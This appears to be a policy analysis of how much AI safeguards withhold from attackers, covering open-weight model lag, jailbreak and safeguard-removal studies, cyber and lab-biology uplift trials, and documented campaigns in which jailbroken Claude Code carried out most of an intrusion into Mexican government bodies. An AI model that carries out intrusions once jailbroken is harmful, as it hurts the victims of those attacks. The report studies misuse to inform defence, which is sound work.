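All of these tests compare closed models with open-weight ones, but the lag that matters to an attacker is between guarded and unguarded models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two closed models that FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak, was at or near the top of Epoch AI's general index when Google released it in February 2026. An attacker who jailbroke it then would have had frontier-level help with almost no lag, although Google could have noticed and closed the account.

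Attackers who run models at home face a longer lag than the published figures, because the best open-weight models are now too large for home computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. An attacker can rent machines or use a company that hosts the model, but then someone else may be able to see what they are doing. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. An attacker working at home might therefore be up to a year behind, compared with only a few months for one with a rented data centre.

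Open-weight models' own safeguards add very little to these delays. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and other institutions ran a standard set of attacks, including retraining, on 21 popular open-weight models and could modify every one to get past its protections, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

Often nobody needs to modify the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the UK institute's short tasks, and the testers asked again. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in the December test.

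In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report similar weaknesses in GLM-5.3. Simple techniques that failed against guarded Claude models got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but the result fits what the government testers found with GLM-5.2.

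A developer can also try to make an open-weight model worse at hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore eliminated about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The rest probably came with better general programming ability. If so, it will be hard to train an excellent programming model that is poor at attacking software.

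### Biology

Much less is known about the lag in biology. The UK institute tested only hacking in its July study and cautioned against applying the result to anything else. Neither government has published an estimate, in months, of the lag for help with biological weapons.

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how detailed its answer was, not whether the answer was correct, so a wrong procedure would score as highly as an equally detailed right one. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards in biology than the US models, but not how much biology it knows.

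There is indirect evidence that GLM-5.2's scientific knowledge isn't far behind GPT-5.5's. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, a difference within the margin of error. But these problems have short, easily checked answers, and they don't test whether a model can help someone get an experiment to work, which is where a lag would matter most for a biological weapon.

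### A lag as time to prepare

If open-weight models will eventually have a capability too, a safeguard can withhold it from attackers only for the length of the lag. AISI describes that period as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Each advance in closed models starts a new period. At any moment, a developer's safeguards mainly withhold capabilities that frontier models gained in the last several months, and this assumes that attackers can't jailbreak the models.

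Anthropic gave this as its reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 before GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar strengths, arrived about five months later. Fasano and colleagues present this as a successful head start. But the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success, because a known flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

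An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a shorter lag. Suppose that a new capability lets attackers exploit a certain type of flaw, and that defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. With a lag of six to ten months, as in 2025, 10% to 25% of the systems would still be vulnerable when an open-weight model caught up. With a lag of four to seven months, 20% to 40% would be. The shorter lag still prevents a lot of harm, but leaves roughly twice as many systems vulnerable.

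Security fixes can help attackers, because software makers often publish a fix's code before most users receive the update, and the code shows where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. So defenders have to get a fix to users quickly as well as write it, and open-weight models leave them less time to do so.

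Z.ai tried to create some preparation time by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Selected security partners took part in the testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have no planned end to the restrictions on their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is about a tenth of the usual lag, which may be enough for a partner to repair a few urgent flaws but is too short for hospitals or small companies to update all their systems.

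Open-weight models can also help defenders, who can run them privately and cheaply. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the organisation SaferAI replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, since a company with its own security engineers might gain as much from a new open-weight model as its attackers, but most organisations have nobody to run one.

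How much the lag helps also depends on the type of attack. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but new vaccines and better disease surveillance can take years. Even if the lag for biological attacks turned out to be five months, as for hacking, it would give much less protection.

Published lags probably understate closed developers' lead, because these developers keep some of their best models unreleased. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports this as a limitation of Epoch AI's figure. The extra lead doesn't make safeguards on public models more valuable, since attackers can't use an unreleased model whether or not it has safeguards. It gives defenders more time only if the developer shares the model with them, or at least warns them about what it can do.

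A developer couldn't decide which requests to refuse from the lag alone, even if it were known exactly, because it doesn't show which steps are hard. In the joint UK and US test in July, the best closed models could often take full control through the Chrome flaws and Kimi K3 never could, so a refusal by the closed models still withheld something Kimi K3 couldn't provide. With the same lag between the models, refusing to write a convincing scam email almost certainly withheld nothing.

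## Tests of which steps remain hard without a frontier model

To learn whether a step is hard without a frontier model, testers have to give it to weaker models, or to people without a frontier model, and see whether they succeed. Researchers have done this for software attacks and laboratory biology. In both fields, the result depended heavily on how much of the work the testers had done in advance.

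### Finding a flaw

The dispute over software attacks began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. In the company's main example, the model independently found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an attack that gave an outsider full control of the machine. If no other model could do this, the restriction kept a major capability from attackers.

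Within two days, the security company AISLE argued that other models could do much of it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes giving eight cheap models the one function (a short section of a program) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Each model got some background on the function and a single request, with no tools for running code. All eight found the flaw. Most were open-weight models. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

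A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classed the OpenBSD code as secure. Fort calls this pattern jagged, meaning that a model's size and price don't reliably predict which flaws it will detect.

A reader then gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated this check three times with each of six models. They found the real flaw every time, but they also reported a flaw in the corrected code in 12 of 18 attempts. Three of the six gave the same verdict on both versions every time, so a user couldn't have used their verdicts to tell which version was dangerous. The corrected function closely resembles the flawed one, so ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms, but someone scanning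 a program with 10,000 functions still couldn't follow up thousands of them.

Fort argues that a good system around the model deals with this by choosing which code to examine, checking the model's findings and throwing out the bad ones. He concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model" (a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy). AISLE's business is building such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But it published the models' full answers, which lets others check its reading of them.

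The obvious objection is that AISLE's test left out the hard step, which is finding the few lines that deserve attention in a large program that can have hundreds of thousands of files. Fort concedes that his results are an upper limit on what the models could do when searching alone, and that some of his prompts contained hints.

Semgrep, another company that sells tools for finding flaws, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Five models looked for the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, first in the whole file and then in just the function containing the flaw, with eight attempts per flaw in each setting. Given whole files, they reported the right flaw as their main finding in only 3 of 80 attempts. Given just the function, the three closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts as open-source, did so in seven of eight attempts.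 Even then, no model reliably gave a complete account of either flaw.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models that failed on whole files, so this kind of search was hard for public frontier models too. Making them refuse it would have protected very little. Restricting Mythos Preview protected more if it was better at searching, but Semgrep didn't test that model.

Semgrep's test was also harder than an attacker's real job because it gave each model only one request per attempt. According to Fort, Anthropic's system ranked files by how promising they looked, ran many copies of Mythos Preview at once and let them test their guesses. Semgrep found that the models did better when a conventional program picked out promising sections first. An attacker can use such a program too, so part of the search may not need AI.

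In June, Fort replied in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, citing flaws found in real, complete programs. FreeBSD credited AISLE and Anthropic with finding three flaws each in its public notices. In OpenSSL, encryption software used across the internet, AISLE had found 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed in three releases since September 2025. Fort compares the work to looking for lost keys in a huge building, where a hundred competent people checking every room may do better than one genius.

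This partly answers the objection, because nobody had isolated the code for AISLE beforehand. But public credits don't show how much each company spent, how many false leads its staff discarded or how thoroughly Anthropic searched those programs. An attacker also can't download AISLE's system. Building a similar one takes security expertise and a lot of programming, though much of that programming is harmless work that a guarded model would do.

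Open-weight models also improved quickly over about two months. By late June, newer Semgrep tests put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos at targeted searches for flaws, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*. A targeted search probably leaves out some of the work of deciding where to look.

### Turning a flaw into a working attack

A defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it, but an attacker needs a working exploit. AISLE's results are therefore more reassuring for defenders than informative about attackers. Fort doesn't claim to match Mythos at building attacks. In his first test, the cheap models reasoned sensibly about how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none found Mythos Preview's way around the main obstacle. Several proposed alternatives, which AISLE didn't test. Fort thought this inventive step might be where Mythos Preview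 really differed, though he expected the gap to narrow once other models could run code and correct their mistakes.

The results Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 in August fit this distinction. The table compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model with restricted access, using figures from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
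|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Building attacks | 130 tasks completed | 247 tasks completed |

The open-weight model had caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. On these figures, a developer gained more by refusing to build attacks than by refusing to look for flaws, which helped little and would also have turned away defenders.

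Working backwards from a published security fix to an attack used to require scarce expertise, according to Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's performance. The model built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, June 8, 2026) reports that each of its Windows attacks took under six hours to create. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could also do some of this work, but less than Mythos Preview. In June, this therefore looked like a good example of a step that was hard without a frontier model, and the safeguards on Anthropic's public models were blocking a useful part of it.

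GLM-5.3 then turned Firefox fixes into working attacks in Epoch AI's October study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Less than five months after Axios reported Anthropic's result, an attacker no longer needed a guarded model for this. The step is therefore no longer hard in every case, and a frontier developer that refuses it for Firefox withholds much less than before. The two results don't show which model is better, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Ament and colleagues counted whole browser releases.

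The step is still hard against some targets. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing, although Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preparation and early trials, before each attack became cheap. That total would deter a casual criminal more than the price of a single attack would.

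Defenders can make a step harder again. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on October 27. The researchers expect similar attacks to be harder from now on.

### Laboratory work in biology

An attacker can find out within minutes whether a software attack works, but a biology experiment can take days or weeks to fail, and the person doing it may not know why it failed. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was unclear, however, whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work.

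The largest public test of this is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025.

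The participants had five tasks related to producing a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing the virus, and measuring RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. The virus used in the trial isn't known to cause disease. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to choose, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The models had their safety filters switched off.

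The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

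The secondary results slightly favoured AI. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the share of people who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

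Because there were few successes, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that the AI models of mid-2025 provided a modest benefit. The study is limited evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues advise against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

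### Knowledge or hands-on skill

One possible explanation is that AI supplies knowledge but beginners lack manual skill, and some evidence supports this. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the laboratory trial with another 2026 study in which beginners worked on biology problems entirely on computers. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, a far larger effect than any in the laboratory. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show movements that are hard to describe.

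The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation as well. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a mentor or AI, although biologists usually learn this from a mentor and the researchers had expected beginners to struggle with it. AI also helped most on this task. Assembling DNA was much harder for the participants, partly because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The models lacked knowledge that newer models may well have.

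So the trial doesn't identify a single hard step. Some participants may have lacked physical skill, and others may have followed bad advice or not known what to ask. People who used AI more didn't do better at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. More experienced users might have got more help from the same models.

A developer can't withhold manual skill or laboratory equipment, but it can refuse to coach someone through an experiment, for example by declining to say what went wrong in a photograph of a failed culture. However, students send the same photographs, and similar help is available from videos and teachers. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Suppliers and laboratories are much better placed than an AI company to control access to both.

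Difficult physical work also limits how many successful attacks a safeguard on knowledge can prevent. Suppose a frontier model raises an attacker's chance of having a workable plan from 30% to 90%, and the laboratory work then succeeds 5% of the time with or without the model. The attacker's chance of success rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. Refusing to help with the plan prevents two-thirds of the successes, but that is only three per hundred attempts. If the laboratory work always succeeded, the same refusal would prevent 60 per hundred. Preventing three may still be worthwhile when the possible harm is an epidemic.

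These numbers would be different for a trained biologist, who already has the physical skills. Missing knowledge is more likely to be the hard step for that person, so a model's refusal could matter more, which a trial with beginners can't measure.

### Later evidence

A newer trial used a better baseline but involved no laboratory work. Before releasing Beam, the AI company Reflection tested whether the model helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the open-weight Kimi K3 did. Graders looked for 14 elements of a workable plan. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave material help. However, the trial was small and one participant's result was an outlier, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

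Even a clear increase in laboratory success may not raise the risk of an outbreak by the same factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if AI made success five times as likely in a future version of the novice trial.

### Recognising a hard step

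In the five-step example earlier, a refusal mattered where the frontier model did much better than anything else the attacker could use. A developer can look for such steps by giving the same work to its own model without safeguards, to the best available unguarded model and to people without AI. A refusal adds almost no protection if all three succeed, as with recognising the FreeBSD flaw once someone has isolated the code. Low success alone isn't a reason to add a safeguard either, because if all three fail, the difficulty of the work already protects people, at least for now.

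The test has to include the whole step. AISLE's test left out most of the search, and the Beam trial left out the laboratory work. The weaker model also needs the tools and repeated attempts a real attacker would have, or the step will look harder than it is. Success should mean a working attack or a healthy cell culture, since a convincing description of either can be wrong.

Taking control through Chrome still looked hard in the autumn of 2026, judging by Ament and colleagues' failed attempts and Kimi K3's earlier failures in the joint British and American test. A developer would be unwise to rely on this step staying hard for long. Axios reported that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 partly by training it on hacking tasks in controlled environments. A computer can often check automatically whether an attempt at such a task has worked, which makes this training easier and may be one reason why hacking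 steps stop being hard within months.

Laboratory work is harder to practise, so physical steps may stay hard for longer. They also take longer to test. Almost eight months passed between the first session of Hong and colleagues' trial and the publication of its results, which is longer than open-weight models lagged behind closed models at hacking in July 2026. If the lag in biology is similar, open-weight models may match the closed models tested in a trial before its results are published.

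## Reports of attackers using several models

Attackers already use several models on one job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly stopping people who appeared to do so. Two hacking campaigns from the following winter are especially well documented because outsiders found files that the attackers left exposed on the internet.

### The intrusion into Mexican government bodies

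Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one or more hackers broke into nine Mexican government bodies and took huge numbers of tax, vehicle and property records. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the evidence, which included long conversations with Claude. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit says that Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, generated and carried out about 75% of the remote hacking. Just over 1,000 requests from the attackers led to more than 5,000 commands.

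The attackers built a program that sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis, and they gave the 2,597 reports it produced to Claude. When Claude ran into problems or needed more information, they also asked ChatGPT how to get further into the networks and how likely they were to be detected, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

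Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined more than 350 files from one of the intrusions, the one into Monterrey's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the same division of work, in which Claude planned the intrusion and built the tools while GPT models processed data and wrote it up in Spanish. Claude also recognised, without being told, that one server might lead to the utility's industrial controls. It tried to guess the password and failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attackers reached the controls. Dragos got its files through Gambit, so its analysis relies on the same evidence as Gambit's.

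This differs from the combination of models in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where the guarded model did only innocent work. Both models here were guarded, and Claude carried out openly harmful steps after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1's work was closer to the innocent part of a divided task, since companies routinely use AI to summarise documents and it is hard to tell from a single document whether it was stolen.

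The jailbreak took 40 minutes, according to Live Science. Claude kept refusing some requests during the campaign, which lasted two and a half months. It questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation and declined to write certain tools, but this didn't stop the campaign.

Anthropic confirmed the jailbreak, said it had banned the accounts involved, and pointed to new misuse detectors in Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports on stolen data and the advice Gambit describes. The statement and Gambit's findings could both be true if OpenAI meant only the requests it had recognised as violations, because its models could have refused those and answered thousands of others. OpenAI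 made its statement in February, before Gambit published its full technical report in April.

Some of the alleged victims also dispute Gambit's account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Claims Journal notes that Gambit released its findings alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention. Dragos' analysis supports Gambit's account of the water utility but doesn't settle what happened at the other institutions.

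The attackers could probably have replaced GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, with an open-weight model, because open-weight models' lag in general ability was already short. Claude's part would have been harder to replace because it involved long stretches of hacking, where the lag was longer. But nobody has tested whether an open-weight model could have done the same work on these networks, so we don't know how much uplift Claude gave.

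### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate devices are firewalls that many companies also use to give their staff remote access. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. Amazon's investigators think the attacker was one person or a small group with low to medium skill, motivated by money. The attacker got in by finding devices with weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the devices themselves.

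The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which Amazon doesn't name. One wrote the tools, planned the attacks and helped with daily work. The second gave extra planning help when the attacker got stuck inside a particular network. Once, the attacker sent the second service a complete map of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked how to break into more of the systems. The attacker hadn't split that request into innocent-looking pieces. Amazon's account doesn't mention any refusals or jailbreaks.

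CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reports that a separate investigation found a server with more than 1,400 files, apparently from the same campaign. The files showed that the attacker had used DeepSeek and Claude. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* says DeepSeek turned information about victims' networks into attack plans, while Claude assessed weaknesses, wrote reports and could run hacking tools without the attacker approving each command. Claude may therefore have been the main service in Amazon's account and DeepSeek the second, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this and says both did some of the planning.

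The AI services helped the attacker much less against well-defended networks. The attacker's notes record repeated failures where victims had updated their software or closed off the usual ways in. When a plan didn't work, the attacker couldn't adapt it or fix the tools, and moved on to an easier victim. AWS concludes that AI let the attacker work faster and at a larger scale but didn't add much technical depth.

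The campaign is a difficult case for the view that developers should guard only the hard steps. It caused its damage through easy steps repeated across hundreds of victims, and neither model got the attacker past the hard ones. A developer that refused help only with advanced hacking would not have blocked most of the campaign. Refusing the easy steps too would have prevented more only if the attacker could not have managed as well with DeepSeek alone. Many models could write simple scripts and sort lists of victims by early 2026, so the attacker could probably have continued, perhaps more slowly.

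### Attackers who went elsewhere

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a rare case in which a developer could see what an attacker did after a refusal. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

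The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models that the operators ran on their own machines. OpenAI doesn't say that either model planned the campaign against Takaichi, and the operation had hundreds of staff who could easily have planned it themselves. The campaign had little effect. Most of the posts OpenAI found got no response, and the most viewed image on one of the sites had 108 views. OpenAI learned that its refusal hadn't stopped the campaign only because the user came back for help with the paperwork.

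Other Chinese operators kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that used it to write posts against American data centres and tariffs. The operators had to hide their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. OpenAI found their use of ChatGPT ironic, since the strategy it had described in February relied on local Chinese models. It said it couldn't tell why these operators had chosen an American one.

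A hacking case from May 2026 comes closest to showing an attacker moving away from guarded models after enforcement. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the working files of a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up DeepSeek to choose targets and attack them automatically. The hacker had also tried Claude Code, but only to check the connection, and had set up Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was the hacker's, before Unit 42 shared its findings.

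Unit 42 thinks the Western companies' controls probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek as the most permissive option. That is plausible, but Unit 42's evidence doesn't establish that the hacker turned to DeepSeek after losing the OpenAI account. Someone based in China might prefer a Chinese service anyway because it is easier to reach. The hacker moved to a more permissive provider and didn't need to download anything. Because the hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, DeepSeek could have blocked the attacks.

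All the automatic attacks in the recovered records failed, because the targets had settings that made the published attack code useless. Unit 42 considers this a narrow escape. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Codex may have helped with these manual attacks, since the hacker had given it access to folders containing attack code used in them. No record of the conversations survived, so we can't tell whether losing access to American models made this hacker less dangerous.

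### Stealing access to guarded models

Some attackers go to considerable trouble to use a guarded model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several groups stole API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account with an AI company. One French-speaking activist hacked political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. People linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

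Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet. The group failed to get access, but it probably wouldn't have tried if it had thought a free downloaded model was just as good.

The thefts are only limited evidence that attackers need a guarded model's abilities. A stolen key also gives the thief free computing power and makes the thief's activity look like the customer's. Anthropic lists both as reasons for the thefts, along with the money from reselling keys. These benefits would make a stolen key attractive even if an open-weight model could do the work equally well. The thefts also make account monitoring harder, because the attacker's requests are mixed with those of a legitimate business that the provider doesn't want to cut off.

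The attackers in Anthropic's report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which involved distillation, used its most capable models, Fable or Mythos. Stricter safeguards may have kept attackers away from these two models, but so may their limited availability during the period the report covers.

### Who appears in the reports

An AI company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. In a November 2025 report that mbgsec (2025) quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that "we only have visibility into Claude usage", but thought the case it described probably reflected how attackers were using frontier models in general. Attackers who use only downloaded models never appear in such companies' reports, so the reports would look much the same whether these attackers were rare or common.

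The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. In June it published a broader study of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking over a year. It selected these from a larger set of bans because it had enough detail about the attackers' methods. Amateurs who gave up after a few refusals would probably leave too little detail to be included. If so, the study would miss many of the people whom safeguards stopped.

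The Mexican, FortiGate and DeepSeek cases are better evidence of what attackers choose, because outsiders found them without relying on an AI company's records. The attackers used Claude for much of the work in the first two cases and DeepSeek for most of the AI work in the third. All three relied on models that other companies ran for them. This counts against the idea that guarded models have become irrelevant to attackers, although three cases are too few to show how common each choice is.

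The three attackers were also careless. The Mexican and FortiGate attackers left their files where anyone could find them, and in the third case the hacker's AI system accidentally exposed the whole working folder to the internet. More careful attackers are also more likely to run a model privately, so that no provider sees their requests. Downloaded models could therefore be much more common among attackers than these cases suggest.

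The Mexican and FortiGate campaigns ended in February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2 came out and even longer before GLM-5.3, so attackers who preferred Claude then might choose differently now. Their preference for Claude also isn't evidence that its safeguards worked, since the Mexican attackers got most of what they wanted from it after 40 minutes.

### What a ban achieves

When a company bans an attacker, the attacker loses access to one model, and how much the ban helps depends on when it comes. The Mexican attackers had already taken an enormous amount of data by the time Gambit's findings became public. Banning their accounts could make further attacks harder but couldn't recover the stolen data.

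Companies can sometimes act earlier against influence campaigns, because the people running them often use AI to build fake profiles and news sites before they have an audience. Anthropic removed an account behind about 70 fake news sites and says it did so before the sites attracted real readers. But the sites had already published at least 8,913 articles, and most of those Anthropic found had drawn little response. Many such campaigns fail without intervention, so it's hard to say how much the ban helped.

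An attacker can also open another account. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce false political news. Replacing a banned account takes such a person some time and perhaps a new phone number. It is harder if the company can recognise the same behaviour in the next account, which is why Anthropic builds detectors from the operations it finds. Neither bans nor detectors affect the attacker's accounts with other companies.

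### What sharing between companies could add

One company's discovery can help another find misuse. OpenAI noticed people returning to its service after it had taken action against them, and it told Anthropic. Anthropic investigated and found someone in Kenya using Claude to write political posts, in batches of 50, that posed as the views of ordinary citizens. It removed the account. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had influenced real people, so the tip probably prevented little harm, but the same kind of tip could help a company find a hacking campaign.

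An example with invented numbers shows how much sharing information could help. Suppose an attacker uses two companies' models, and each company independently has a 30% chance of detecting the misuse. If they don't share information, the chance that both ban the attacker is 9%. If each always warns the other, and the warned company can always find the attacker's account, the chance rises to 51%. If the warned company can find the account only half the time, the chance is 30%. It would be lower still if the attacker used different names, payment details and connections with each company.

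Sharing also spreads mistakes. If each company wrongly bans one ordinary user in 1,000 and automatically copies the other's bans, someone who uses both services has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly banned from both. Without sharing, that would almost never happen by chance. A company that receives a warning should therefore investigate for itself before it bans anyone, as Anthropic did in the Kenyan case.

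In the Mexican intrusion, sharing records between Anthropic and OpenAI during the attack might have helped OpenAI understand what it was processing. OpenAI's own records would have shown someone sending a large volume of Spanish-language government data for analysis, which a contractor might do legitimately. Anthropic's records would have shown commands running on government networks. Together, the records would have made it much clearer that the data was stolen. But the companies would have to work out how to compare them without exposing innocent customers' conversations.

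AI companies also depend on outside investigators to uncover the parts of an attack that none of them can see. Gambit saw both halves of the Mexican operation because it found the attackers' records. Amazon passed technical details of the FortiGate campaign to its partners, and Unit 42 shared its findings with OpenAI and with other security companies. Such investigators can even discover that an attacker used a downloaded model if they find the attacker's machine or files.

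Sharing warnings about attackers works only among companies that take part. If Anthropic had detected the FortiGate attacker and warned every other American developer, the attacker could still have used DeepSeek unless DeepSeek had also acted on the warning.

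## The record of spam and phone fraud where defences were uneven

Email and phone companies faced this problem long before AI developers did. Some protected their networks well and others hardly at all, and criminals could choose between them. Criminologists call it displacement when attackers respond to a defence by moving to other targets, places or tools. If every attacker moved and then did as much harm as before, the defence would prevent no harm overall.

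### Spam after McColo

On November 11, 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian company that hosted servers for other businesses. Its customers included the people controlling six major botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), machines controlled from McColo had sent more than 75% of the world's spam. Those machines still worked after the disconnection, but nobody could send them commands.

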